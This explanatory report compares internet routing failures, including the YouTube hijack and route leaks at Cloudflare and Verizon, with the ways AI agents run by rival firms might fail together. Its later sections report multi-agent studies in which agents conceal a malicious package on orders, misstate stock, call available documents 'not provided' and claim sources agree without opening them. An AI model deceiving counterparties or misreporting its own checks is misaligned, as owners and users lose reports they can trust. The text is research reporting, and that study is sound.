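# How AI agents run by rival firms may fail together: lessons from internet routing

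## How do separately owned networks and separately owned agents connect?

The internet consists of roughly 80,000 separately run networks. They are owned by telephone companies, universities, banks, cloud firms and governments, many of which compete with one another, and no central body directs the traffic. A message from a laptop in Lagos to a server in Oslo usually crosses several of these networks, and each operator relies on neighbouring networks to learn where to send it next. The internet has worked this way for more than three decades, and engineers have kept a public record of what went wrong, including false routes that cut off whole services and commercial disputes in which two companies stopped exchanging traffic and left customers unable to reach parts of the internet.

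AI agents, software systems that use a language model to carry out tasks for someone, are starting to interact under similar conditions. A buyer's agent may have to deal with a seller's agent that a different firm built and runs for its own benefit, and no one has authority over both. It is not yet known whether the failures of routing will recur among agents. Few published works address this question directly, and understanding it requires some knowledge of how networks connect and how agents do.

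### Networks, prefixes and announcements

Here, "network" means what engineers call an autonomous system, which is one or more networks that a single organisation runs under its own routing policy. Each autonomous system has its own identifying number and holds blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes. Engineers write a prefix as a starting address, a slash and a number, and a larger number after the slash means a smaller block. For example, 10.20.0.0/22 stands for 1,024 consecutive addresses, and 10.20.1.0/24 stands for 256 of those.

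Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to send their neighbours messages, called announcements, that list the prefixes they can reach. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly survey from the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes the procedure. When a router receives a route to a prefix from a neighbour, it compares that route with the ones it has stored from other neighbours. If the new route is better, the router adopts it and announces it to its own neighbours, giving itself as the next step. If a neighbour later withdraws the route, the router switches to the best one it still has and announces that. If it has none left, it sends a withdrawal.

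Five invented networks are enough to show this at work:

- Bookshop, which holds the prefix 10.20.0.0/22
- North, a provider that Bookshop pays for its connection
- South, a second provider, which exchanges traffic with North without payment
- University, which pays South
- Hospital, which pays both North and South so that it stays online if one of them fails

Bookshop announces its prefix to North. The announcement includes an AS path, the list of networks it has passed through, which so far contains only Bookshop. North adds itself and announces the path "North, Bookshop" to South and Hospital. South adds itself and announces "South, North, Bookshop" to University and Hospital. When a student at the university orders a novel, the order follows that list from left to right, through South and North to Bookshop, so traffic runs in the opposite direction to the announcements.

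Hospital now has two routes to the same prefix, one through two networks and one through three. Other things being equal, its router picks the shorter route, through North. Operators can set preferences that override length, and often do so because of cost. A router also uses the path to prevent loops, by discarding any announcement whose path already contains its own network.

Nobody in this example sees the whole arrangement. University's operators know only what South has announced to them. The same is true on the real internet. According to APNIC's survey, there is "no single authoritative view" of the routing table, and the number of prefixes visible from different observation points varies by around 50,000. An ordinary announcement also contains no proof that Bookshop holds the addresses, so North and South either take that on trust or check it by other means, such as RPKI, a system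 of certificates that engineers added to routing much later.

The real table is far larger. An automated report posted on 17 October 2026 to RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, counted 79,532 networks and 1,083,516 prefixes, with an average AS path of 4.7 networks. Only 11,176 of the networks carried traffic for others, while the remaining 68,356 appeared only as the origin of their own prefixes, as Bookshop does. Most owners therefore depend on a fairly small minority of intermediaries and have contracts with only a few of them.

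### Which route wins, and who may receive it

Two rules do most of the work in the failures that operators have recorded.

Under the first, routers prefer the more specific prefix. Suppose a router has one route for 10.20.0.0/22 and another for 10.20.1.0/24, and a packet arrives for 10.20.1.7, which is in both blocks. The router follows the route for the smaller block, however long its path, because path length matters only between routes to the same prefix. Operators can use this to spread load. Bookshop might bring most of its traffic in through North and announce one /24 through a second provider. APNIC counted about 544,000 of these more specific prefixes in January 2026, slightly over half of the table. But the rule applies no matter who made the announcement. If University's operators mistyped a setting and announced 10.20.1.0/24 as their own, every router that accepted the announcement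 would send them the traffic for a quarter of Bookshop's addresses.

The second rule limits who may receive a route, and it depends on the business relation between neighbours. A customer pays a provider to reach the rest of the internet. Peers exchange traffic for each other's customers, usually without payment, as North and South do. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2022), in *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages*, an internet standard, give the resulting rules of propagation, which come down to this:

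- A network may announce its own prefixes, and routes it learned from customers, to any neighbour.
- A network may announce routes it learned from a peer or a provider only to its customers.

Hospital learned the route "North, Bookshop" from a provider, and it has no customers, so it should announce that route to nobody. Suppose it announces the route to South, its other provider, anyway. South now has a path to Bookshop through a paying customer, and operators commonly prefer such paths because they earn money on them. South's traffic for Bookshop would then go through lines that Hospital bought for its own use, and Hospital would pay both providers for that traffic. This is a route leak, an announcement that travels further than the business relations allow. *Route-Leak Problem Definition* (Sriram, 2016) describes this case, in which a customer with two providers passes one provider's route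 to the other, as a common form of leak.

Azimov and colleagues add that "customer", "provider" and "peer" describe limits on where a route may go, which need not match who pays whom. They also point out that operators have traditionally enforced the rule through their own router settings, and that nothing checks whether the two operators on a connection agree on their relation. An ordinary announcement has no label showing these relations, so a network several steps away may be unable to tell a leaked route from a proper one. Their standard adds such a label.

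### What an agent is, and whom it acts for

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, and the model receives the outcome and plans the next step. The model itself only produces output such as text, which the software turns into a database search, an email or a payment. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent under this definition, because it has no loop in which to try something else after a failure.

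The owner of an agent (the "principal" is the term in many papers) is the person or organisation it acts for. The owner gives the agent a mandate, which is authority to do certain things within limits and until a set time. For example, a mandate might allow an agent to buy a replacement part for a particular car, spending no more than $200 and ordering no later than Friday. Mandates get more complicated when an agent creates other agents to do part of the job. Reid and colleagues argue that the new agents should generally receive only a subset of the first agent's permissions.

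### One purchase, step by step

Two protocols now handle most connections between agents and the outside world. Jones (2026) writes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) began as "a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data, and services". The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, says version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) calls it the first stable version. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation.

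The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the division of labour with a car repair shop. The shop's agent needs part number 12345 for a 2018 Toyota Camry and contacts a parts supplier's agent. If we add the $200 mandate and use the protocols as they stood in late 2026, the purchase might go as follows.

1. The shop's agent looks up the repair procedure in a manual database, using MCP. Since the version of 28 July 2026, as the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains, every request stands alone, with no opening handshake and no session. It carries the protocol version, the name of the tool, the arguments, and the name and version of the client program. Permission to use the tool is a separate matter, which MCP leaves to OAuth, the web's usual standard for giving programs limited access.
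2. The agent fetches the supplier's agent card, a file at a fixed address on the supplier's website. The card lists who runs the supplier's agent, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
3. The agent sends a message over A2A asking whether the part is in stock. The supplier's agent opens a task, with an identifier and a status such as "submitted" or "working".
4. The supplier's agent checks its own stock system, perhaps through MCP. The shop's agent sees none of this. A2A treats the other side as opaque, so the tools, memory, model and plans behind the card stay hidden.
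5. The supplier stocks both a new part and a reconditioned one. The task moves to "input required", and the shop's agent chooses the reconditioned part at $140.
6. Before it places the order, the supplier's agent needs approval, so the task moves to "authorisation required". The shop's agent can answer, negotiate or refuse, or pass the request up to a human at the shop.
7. Payment goes through yet another protocol. The documentation of AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, assigns data to MCP, tasks and messages to A2A, and payment mandates to itself.
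8. The supplier's agent returns an order confirmation, which A2A calls an artifact, and marks the task "completed". A further message to that task produces an error; a second order needs a new task.

A supplier with no agent could offer ordinary shop tools through MCP instead. The post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the buyer's agent calling a tool to create a basket, receiving an identifier for it, and passing that identifier back each time it adds an item. A tool can also pause to request confirmation. The protocol now allows this only while the server is processing a request from the client, so any prompt that reaches the user traces back to something the user or their agent started.

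The protocols set the format of these exchanges but leave much of the substance to the parties. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains that a supplier can sign its agent card, and that a valid signature shows the card is intact. The buyer must still decide whether to do business with the organisation that signed it. The "authorisation required" status grants no permission by itself, and an approval that resolves one interruption does not automatically cover later messages. Credentials should travel by a separate channel, because if they passed along a chain of delegation, every agent in the chain could read them. A2A has no standard registry of agents and no agreed meaning for the skills that a card lists. A valid A2A message can also be false, for example when the supplier's agent reports that a sold-out part is in stock.

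Adoption figures suggest a lot of interest in agent protocols. MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, and Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A. But these figures measure installation and endorsement, so they are weak evidence of how often strangers' agents make purchases like this one. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely set out to make agents coordinate with one another. The agents that firms do expose to outsiders mostly do narrow work such as processing documents or answering customers' questions. Evidence about agents of rival owners therefore has to come largely from experiments and early incidents, whereas routing has decades of operational history.

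### The comparison

Others have gone to the internet for lessons about agents. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, present their paper as the first systematic attempt, and draw five themes from the internet's history: scalability, security, real-time performance, high performance and manageability. Those are mostly matters of engineering design. A comparison with the record of routing failures and disputes needs different pairs:

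| Internet routing | Dealings between agents | Supposed likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Agent owner | Sets its own policy, with no common superior |
| Announcement that a prefix is reachable | Claim, such as "in stock at $140" | The recipient acts on it, often without proof |
| Transit: carrying traffic onward for others | Delegation: passing a task to a further agent | The outcome depends on parties the first owner did not choose |
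| Neighbour | Counterparty agent | The party dealt with directly, and often the only visible one |

The first row pairs a network with an agent's owner because owners set policies, sign contracts and bear losses. The agent itself is more like a router, except that it interprets language instead of applying fixed rules.

This table is a hypothesis, since systems with similar structures can still behave differently. But each row implies something observable. If a claim works like an announcement, one agent's false statement should spread through other agents that never checked it. If counterparties are like neighbours, a quarrel between two firms should be able to harm uninvolved customers. Where the evidence on agents contradicts a row, that comparison fails, and we can learn little about that aspect of agents from the routing record.

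### Three settings

Much also depends on how many rules the owners already share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The repair shop and the parts supplier might be branches of one chain, whose head office can inspect or switch off either agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. For example, the shop and the supplier might both join an online parts marketplace with membership terms and a complaints process. Each firm controls its own agent and relies on the marketplace to hold the other to the terms. Open environments have no such framework. The shop's agent finds the supplier's card on the web without any prior agreement between the firms, and any order comes from standards that each has adopted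 voluntarily.

The internet most resembles the open environment. Bookshop and University depend on each other's good behaviour without any contract between them, and nobody can order both to change a setting. Parts of the internet do look federated, though, because neighbouring networks have agreements and registries keep common records of who holds which addresses. Reid and colleagues take distrust to be the default stance in an open environment, with every interaction contained and verified, but routing developed with much looser habits. APNIC describes an "extensive reliance on enlightened self-interest" among operators even now, and Azimov and colleagues attribute most route leaks to wrong or missing filters and poor coordination between networks. Operators have thus run an open system with a level of trust that would suit a federated one, and firms whose agents deal with strangers could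 easily do the same.

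## How does one network's false route become everyone's outage?

On 24 February 2008, YouTube became unreachable from much of the internet for about two hours because Pakistan Telecom had tried to block the site for Pakistani users. The government had ordered the block over a video it considered anti-Islamic. Madory (2023) explains in *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents* that the company carried out the order by announcing part of YouTube's address space itself, so that its customers' requests would go to its own routers and be discarded. But it also passed the announcement to its international providers, which spread it around the world.

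### The YouTube incident, minute by minute

*YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the internet address registry for Europe and the Middle East, reconstructs the incident from observation points that record the route announcements networks send one another. Times are in UTC.

- **Before 18:47.** YouTube announces 208.65.152.0/22. The three addresses behind youtube.com all lie in one quarter of it, 208.65.153.0/24, which nobody announces separately.
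- **18:47.** Pakistan Telecom announces that /24 as its own. PCCW Global, one of its providers, accepts the announcement and passes it on. Within two minutes the false route reaches its widest spread among the observation points.
- **20:07.** YouTube announces the same /24. Routers now hold two routes to one prefix and choose between them by ordinary rules such as path length, so Pakistan Telecom still attracts some of the traffic.
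- **20:18.** YouTube announces the two halves of the /24 as separate /25s. Any router that receives these will prefer them.
- **20:51.** Pakistan Telecom's number starts to appear twice in the AS path of its announcements. The path is now longer, and more routers switch to YouTube.
- **21:01.** PCCW withdraws every prefix that Pakistan Telecom originates, and the hijack ends. PCCW keeps carrying the routes of other Pakistani networks that connect through Pakistan Telecom.

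YouTube took 80 minutes to respond, and even then it could only compete with the false route, not remove it. The two /25s should have won everywhere, but they did not spread far. When RIPE NCC checked afterwards, 112 observation points had YouTube's /22, 105 had its /24 and only 21 had the /25 it looked up, probably because many operators ignore blocks smaller than a /24 to keep the routing table manageable. If so, announcing even smaller blocks would not have helped YouTube.

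The two competing routes for the /24 could be very closely matched. RIPE NCC's own network had a path to Pakistan Telecom that listed four networks, including itself, and the path it later used to reach YouTube also listed four. It kept using the false route until 20:52, just after the repeated number had lengthened the path to Pakistan Telecom.

The observation points record announcements and cannot measure traffic, so the study gives no figure for how many people lost access.

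### A false claim, an unchecked claim and a rule that favoured it

Pakistan Telecom made the false claim when it announced addresses it did not hold. By itself, the announcement would have cut off YouTube only for Pakistan Telecom's own customers, which is roughly what the government wanted.

The outage became global because PCCW accepted the claim without checking it. PCCW could have kept a list of the prefixes its customer was entitled to announce and rejected all others. RIPE NCC points out that operators can stop such announcements from spreading by configuring their routers properly, and it runs a registry of routes to help them do so. BGP does not require any check. According to SSAC, which advises the internet's naming body, ICANN, on security, engineers designed the protocol when the internet had only a few hundred networks, whose operators all trusted one another.

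Routers prefer the smaller block, so every router that received both routes chose the false /24 over YouTube's /22, however far it was from Pakistan. After 20:07 the two companies were announcing identical prefixes, and some traffic returned to YouTube even though PCCW was still passing on the false route. This is a rough test, but it suggests that Pakistan Telecom would probably have captured only some of YouTube's traffic if it had announced the whole /22 from the start.

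Removing any one of these causes would have prevented the outage or made it smaller. An agent that repeated a supplier's unverified stock report would be in PCCW's position, though only experiments can show how often agents do that. Network operators have since repeated Pakistan Telecom's mistake. According to Madory, telecoms companies in Myanmar in 2021 and Russia in 2022 tried to block Twitter in the same way and disrupted it for users abroad.

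### How a deleted condition leaked routes from Miami

A network can also cause an outage without claiming anyone else's addresses. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, did this on 22 January 2026. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) is the company's own account.

Cloudflare had been sending some traffic for its data centre in Bogotá through Miami. When new infrastructure made the detour unnecessary, Cloudflare's engineers set out to stop announcing Bogotá's prefixes from Miami. The Miami router had an export policy, a set of rules for which routes to announce to which neighbours. One rule, in effect, was to announce any route that was both internal and on the list of Bogotá prefixes. The engineers deleted the list, which left a rule to announce every internal route.

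On that make of router, "internal" includes routes that one Cloudflare router has learned from another. Many of those had originally come from Cloudflare's peers. The router therefore announced all the IPv6 prefixes that Cloudflare shares across its own backbone to its BGP neighbours in Miami. (IPv6 is the newer of the internet's two address systems, and the leak did not touch the older one.)

The engineers merged the change into Cloudflare's automation code at 19:52 UTC, and the automation applied it to the router at 20:25. The network team began investigating at 20:40. At 20:50 an operator reversed the change by hand and paused the automation so that it could not apply the error again. The leak lasted 25 minutes. Herdes and Strickx remark that the change "looks innocent at a glance", and it does, because the edit only removed lines.

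The announcements the company published show where the routes went. One AS path, 64112 22850 174 3356 13335 32934, reads from right to left. The route began at Meta (32934), a peer of Cloudflare (13335). Cloudflare passed it to Lumen (3356), one of its providers. This broke the rule that a peer's routes may go only to customers. Lumen passed the route to Cogent (174), which passed it further. In another path, Telia (1299) received the route from Lumen and passed it on. Lumen, Cogent and Telia are among the largest carriers of other networks' traffic.

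The path listed its true origin, and the same list of networks would have been proper if Meta had been a paying customer of Cloudflare. The route was false only in implying that Cloudflare was offering to carry the world's traffic to Meta through Miami. In fact, Cloudflare's firewall filters there accepted only traffic for its own services and customers. At the peak, they discarded about 12 gigabits per second of traffic meant for other networks. Cloudflare's link between Miami and Atlanta also became congested, so some of its customers lost data or had slower connections.

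Cloudflare has since decided to make its routers refuse to export any route tagged as coming from a peer or provider, and to test automatically for rules with empty conditions. It is also preparing to use the BGP roles that Azimov and colleagues standardised. But its account compares the leak to an outage it caused in 2020, so the company made a similar mistake despite knowing the danger well.

### The kinds of leak

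Sriram and colleagues sort route leaks into six types, and Cloudflare's was a mixture of types 3 and 4.

| Type | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes one provider's route to another provider | Telekom Malaysia, 2015: about 179,000 prefixes |
| 2 | Passes one peer's route to another peer | Cases where three or more very large networks appear in a row in an AS path |
| 3 | Passes a provider's route to a peer | Part of the Cloudflare leak |
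| 4 | Passes a peer's route to a provider | Hathway, 2015: 336 Google prefixes |
| 5 | Learns a route from one provider and announces it to another as its own | China Telecom, 2010 |
| 6 | Lets internal prefixes out, often smaller blocks | Two networks, 2014: about 22,000 prefixes |

In types 1 to 4, a network passes an unchanged route to networks that should not receive it. In type 5, the network names itself as the route's origin, but traffic sometimes still arrives because the network has kept a working path to the true holder. The YouTube incident fits none of the six types very well, because Pakistan Telecom made up a smaller address block and meant to discard the traffic.

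Madory uses a simpler division. In a false origin, a network announces addresses it has no right to, as Pakistan Telecom did. In a path error, a network inserts itself into the route to someone else's addresses, as Cloudflare did. The two need different remedies because RPKI, which checks who may originate a prefix, generally doesn't catch path errors.

### When the mistake outlives its maker

The earliest famous case began on 25 April 1997, when a router at the internet provider MAI, network number 7007, received about 23,000 routes from a smaller provider downstream. MAI did not filter that provider's routes. In *7007 Explanation and Apology*, MAI's director of network services (Bono, 1997) says the router then split the routes into smaller blocks and stripped out their AS paths, for reasons he could not explain. The router ended up with more than 73,000 routes that made MAI look like the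 origin of a large part of the internet. Routers elsewhere preferred these routes because they covered smaller blocks, and the missing paths also made them look short.

MAI's monitoring detected the problem, and by 11:45 a.m., 15 minutes after it started, staff had shut down the connection with Sprint, the large network that was spreading the routes. At 12:15 they unplugged everything. Ten minutes later Sprint called to say it could still see the routes, although the router had no power.

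Bradner (1997), in *An Internet logic brownout*, reports that the trouble faded within an hour or so in most places but lasted up to seven and a half hours in a few. He blames a bug or feature that kept bad routes in circulation after their source had gone. The router maker Cisco soon corrected the fault. In June, however, Partan (1997), in *Routing problems at sprintnap?*, explained that bad routes from a new incident still lingered in places because some operators were running the old software. So in 1997 a network could find its mistake within minutes, withdraw it and disconnect itself completely, but still be unable to end the disruption, because that depended on the software in other networks' routers.

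### The large network in the middle

The leak of 24 June 2019 is the best case for studying how networks handle a bad route they receive, because only some of them passed it on.

The outage began with DQE Communications, a Pennsylvania provider that used a route optimiser, which is software that splits prefixes into smaller blocks so that a network can steer its traffic more finely. In one example from Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*, a Cloudflare /20 block became two /21s. These smaller routes should have stayed inside DQE, but DQE announced them to a customer, the metals company Allegheny Technologies, which announced them to its other provider, Verizon. Verizon then announced them to the rest of the internet, and traffic for Amazon, Cloudflare and many others headed towards Allegheny's connection.

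Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, used archived announcements to trace the leak of routes to Cloudflare, which lasted from 10:34 to 12:39 UTC and included at least 101 routes. A count made during the incident found about 2,400 affected networks. At the worst point, Cloudflare lost around 15% of its global traffic.

Cogent, Sprint, Vodafone and several other large networks accepted the routes from Verizon. Telia, NTT and AT&T did not appear in the leaked paths, which Levy attributes to a simple filter. The largest networks all connect directly to one another, so none of them should receive from another a path that also passes through a third. The filter discards any such route. AT&T was also rejecting routes that failed an RPKI check. Unlike its graph for Verizon, Cloudflare's graph of traffic with AT&T looks ordinary for that day.

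The filter doesn't catch every leak, though. In the 2026 leak, the path that Telia received from Lumen contained only Cloudflare and Meta beyond Lumen. Neither belongs to that small group of top carriers, so a filter that looks for a second top carrier would not have flagged it.

Verizon was better placed to stop the 2019 leak than anyone further away, because the routes came from its own customer, Allegheny. It could have capped the number of prefixes it would accept from Allegheny, or checked them against the public routing registries, which listed none of the Cloudflare routes under that customer. Cloudflare blamed "sloppiness or laziness", but it was an injured party writing on the day of the incident, and it had no explanation from Verizon, which had not replied to its messages more than eight hours after the leak began.

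Such filtering is also harder for some customers than for others. A short list would have been enough for a steel company with two providers. But on 1 April 2025 Voxility, a company that protects networks against floods of hostile traffic, leaked 31,258 routes to Lumen. *Beyond Their Intended Scope* (Madory, 2025) notes that the registry entry for Voxility's customers expands to 28,720 networks and about 1.5 million prefixes, which is most of the routing table, so a filter built from it would have let nearly everything through.

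Lumen preferred Voxility's leaked routes because they came from a customer, the commercial reason already described, and because their paths were shorter. Some of the affected networks had contributed to this difference in length by repeating their own AS numbers in the AS path, which operators do to make certain routes less attractive and steer traffic elsewhere.

### How often routes leak, and how often it matters

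Famous outages are a poor guide to how often routing errors happen. Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson (2002) made the first systematic count in *Understanding BGP Misconfiguration*. For 21 days from late December 2001, they collected route announcements from 23 vantage points and picked out changes that lasted less than a day, assuming that deliberate policy changes usually last longer. They emailed the operators involved to ask whether each change was an error, and tested whether the addresses could still be reached.

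Errors were routine. They affected between 200 and 1,200 prefixes a day, or 0.2 to 1.0% of the routing table at the time, and nearly three in four new announcements were mistakes. Yet only 4% of the wrongly originated prefixes lost connectivity. The share was higher by incident, at 13%, because the largest incidents tended to be harmless. In most of those, a network announced its own addresses in needlessly small pieces. Of the confirmed errors in which a network announced an unrelated network's addresses, 44% disrupted connectivity.

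Those percentages cover false or unintended origins. For route leaks in the strict sense, operators mostly reported extra traffic, with some congestion and only a few complete outages. Mahajan and colleagues extrapolated from the incidents operators explained to all the incidents detected, and estimated about 25 disruptive origin errors a day, against roughly 1,000 ordinary failures. They treat their totals as a lower bound because they had useful replies for under a third of the origin incidents and could see only errors that spread widely. The routing table is now several times larger, so these rates may not hold today.

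One of their findings applies directly to PCCW and Verizon. In 46% of the confirmed origin incidents, operators had announced routes assuming that their provider would filter them out, and were surprised to learn that anyone beyond the provider could see them. Each side had relied on the other to check the routes. Filters that worked could also hide errors, because they dropped bad announcements without notifying the customer.

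The difficulty at present is that monitoring services report large numbers of leaks, many of them very brief. APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) explains how these brief leaks arise. When a network withdraws a prefix, routers elsewhere fall back on the remaining routes, some of which are improper paths that nobody would normally use. On 31 March 2026, the monitoring service Cloudflare Radar reported a leak of a single prefix that was being withdrawn. At the observation point the article examines, the leaked route appeared twice, and each time a proper route replaced it within a second. Other examples lasted about two seconds and almost a minute.

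The article concludes that many, perhaps most, of the leaks on Radar are of this kind and have little or no effect on traffic. It supports this expert's judgement with worked examples but doesn't measure the percentage. The judgement explains why a raw count of leaks is a poor measure of harm, and why a leak can easily coincide with a political event by chance, as one did in Venezuela in January 2026. Short leaks are still useful for diagnosis. Alexander Azimov, one of the engineers behind the BGP roles standard, argued in reply to an earlier version of this criticism that each one exposes a missing filter that could later let a serious leak through.

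Far fewer incidents have global reach. Qrator Labs' *Q2 2025 DDoS, bots and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2025) lists ten global route leaks and four global hijacks in one quarter, the firm's record at the time. Its *Q1, 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026) lists seven leaks and one hijack. Antipov's *Интернет лихорадит* (2026) reports that the security company Curator counted 11 leaks in the third quarter. These counts amount to roughly one serious leak every week or two, among a great many that have no noticeable effect.

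Better filtering seems to have limited the spread of many leaks. On 1 May 2025 the American provider Cox announced about 4,650 extra routes for several hours. According to APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025), the routes never reached many networks, because RPKI checks marked nearly all the routes invalid. Madory likewise finds that networks now often stop leaks from spreading beyond the country or region where they start.

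### Why other networks bear the cost

A bad route announcement attracts other people's traffic. If the network that made the announcement lacks the capacity to carry that traffic, most of the lost messages belong to those other people. In his analysis of the Voxility leak, Madory observes that more traffic is often dropped than arrives by a detour. YouTube lost visitors within the first minutes of Pakistan Telecom's mistake, while Pakistan Telecom itself lost little until PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's prefixes.

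The damage also reaches companies whose addresses never appeared in the leak. When Telekom Malaysia leaked its routes in June 2015, the carrier Level 3 accepted them, and the redirected traffic flooded Level 3's network. Kephart, in *Route Leak Causes Global Outage in Level 3 Network*, examined the website of the bank Capital One, which relied on Level 3 as a main provider. The site's availability fell below 50% for hours, and packet loss often exceeded 30%. The bank's own routes did not change during the outage, so monitoring its prefixes would have shown nothing wrong.

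Deliberate hijacks can harm people even further from the hijacked network. Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* describes an attacker who hijacked the addresses of the software company Softaculous, used them to obtain a fraudulent security certificate, and used the certificate to deliver a malicious update to some of the company's customers.

The provider that first accepts a false route is usually best placed to prevent the outage. But it has to build and maintain the filters, while much of the benefit goes to others who pay it nothing, and it may earn money on the extra traffic from its customer. Accepting a false route can also hurt the provider and its users. Level 3's own network suffered badly in 2015, and Verizon's users lost access to websites in 2019, while AT&T's users were spared because AT&T had filters. Self-interest therefore gives a large network some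 reason to check routes, but less than the total harm would justify.

Weak feedback probably makes this worse. Mahajan and colleagues found that some operators could detect a loss of connectivity only when customers complained. But people who can't open a website tend to complain to the website or their own provider, and it may be that neither has any dealings with the network that made the mistake.

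## Do agents check what another owner's agent tells them?

PCCW passed on Pakistan Telecom's false route without checking it. An agent can check more than a router can, since it can read a claim, compare it with other documents and ask questions. The most direct evidence on whether agents do this comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the business software company Salesforce. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents with different owners had to finish a job together, and found none in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim.

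### Separate containers and private briefs

Each agent worked in its own container, a sealed software environment with documents, passwords and network access that the other agents could not see. It also had a private brief on who its owner was and what that owner wanted. No agent could complete the job alone, and the agents could reach one another only through a message service, which let them list the other agents, send messages and wait for replies. The lead agent could also file the finished work.

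The agents ran on Claude Code (with the models Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), Codex (two GPT-5.6 models) and Cursor (Grok 4.6). Their 488 scenarios fell into eight families:

| Family | Owners' interests | Scenarios | Typical job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Shared | 224 | Draft a document from records that several specialists hold |
| Customer records | Shared | 48 | Collect decisions from other agents and update a sales database |
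| Risk management | Shared | 19 | Answer a question about a recent event with limited web access |
| Evolving enterprise | Shared | 83 | Answer data requests while new specialist agents join |
| Software engineering | Partly shared | 46 | Approve or block a release |
| Security | Partly shared | 10 | Report on an intrusion while one agent has orders to hide the cause |
| Commerce | Opposed | 32 | Buy goods, bid in auctions, settle payment disputes |
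| Contract negotiation | Opposed | 26 | Agree a contract, or compensation for poor service |

Owners shared a goal in 374 of these scenarios and had opposed interests in only 58. Most of the scenarios therefore involve partners, who have less reason than rivals to mislead each other.

The team scored each run in three ways. They used container logs to see what each agent did, such as which tools it called. They marked the finished work, for instance by comparing a database with the correct result. They also rated each agent's messages for leaks, misrepresentation, failure to verify and disloyalty to its owner. The logs are especially useful for checking claims that agents often make, such as "I have no access" or "nobody provided that document".

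### Four categories of failure

From these records the team drew up a list of 20 kinds of failure in four categories.

*Discovery and delegation* covers agents that never find out what another agent can do, or never pass it the work. In one task, a team had to report who had won the 2026 World Cup final, and only one agent, running on Cursor, could reach the web. When its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests, it didn't try a shell command. It told the agent responsible for the answer that it could not verify the result, and the team scored zero. A Codex agent in the same position tried a shell command and found that Spain had won by one goal after extra time. Discovery also depended heavily on how the task was worded. Lead agents tended to contact others when the task named the documents those agents held, but often contacted nobody when it didn't, even though they had a directory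 in both cases.

*Grounding and consistency* covers agents that are wrong about what other agents hold, and pairs of agents whose records disagree. In one case, a lead agent comparing market-share figures for a legal case filed a memorandum that listed an expert report and a spreadsheet of sales data as "not provided". It had not contacted the two agents in its directory that held them.

*Verification* covers claims an agent accepts without testing and contradictions it notices but does nothing about. A shopper's agent needed eight tents by a deadline. The merchant's agent claimed that only two were left and that the other six depended on a factory restock 18 days away. The shop's public shipping list showed a carton of the same tent about to leave the warehouse, and the shopper's agent objected, "That does not add up." The merchant had 40 in stock, but its agent refused to give stock figures.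 The shopper's agent gave up and recorded that it had bought nothing.

*Conduct and fidelity* covers agents that act against their owner's legitimate interests or against the rules of the exchange. Before one software release, a security agent asked the release agent whether the program contained a certain malicious package. The release agent had private instructions to cover up the problem and refused to share the full list of packages. The security agent filed a decision to block the release and the release agent filed one to ship it, but the procedure did not make the block binding.

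### What counted as a check

The security agent did not take the release agent's word, and the shopper's agent spotted a contradiction. Agents in the study sometimes redid a calculation, compared a statement with their own files or demanded evidence. But the central finding is that Shekkizhar and colleagues never saw an agent fetch a document again, or go back to a database or website, to check whether a counterparty's factual claim was true.

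Often an agent could not check what another owner's agent told it, because the only copy of the evidence was in another agent's container. Some of the 2,500 runs therefore gave agents no chance to check. A fairer test is the version of the World Cup task in which every agent could use the web. The coordinating agent received quotations from two others and filed the answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", without opening any of the pages. The answer was correct and the run got full marks.

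Agents did check each other's claims where the procedure required it. In one scenario, an agent had to hand over a trained AI model for release. It first submitted a digital fingerprint of the file, and the release agent then picked positions at which to compare values. The release agent picked new positions each round, so the other agent could not pass by correcting only the values it had got wrong. The first round failed, with a difference of nearly 13.8. Rounds three and four showed no difference, and the release went ahead.

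A procedure can also protect an agent from its own mistakes. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models bargain over prices. Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a deal that would have lost its side money, even though it had access to its own price limit. In 11 of those cases, it had recommended rejecting the offer in its written reasoning, and the experiment's software blocked all 13 attempts.

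An enforced check covers only what its designers put into it. In a Salesforce scenario about a disputed $428 order, an escrow agent, which holds a buyer's money until delivery, compared the tracking numbers from the buyer and seller. They differed, so it refused to pay the seller, as its policy required. The policy also allowed a refund if the seller's parcel had gone to the wrong postcode. The seller's agent claimed that the postcode matched, and the escrow agent accepted this, although the seller's own filed record listed a different one. The buyer got no refund.

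*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result in simulated markets. Customers' agents bought services from expert agents that had more information about what the customers needed. A rule that stopped experts from overcharging brought little benefit, perhaps because experts could still provide more or less service than customers needed.

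### Agreements that passed every test

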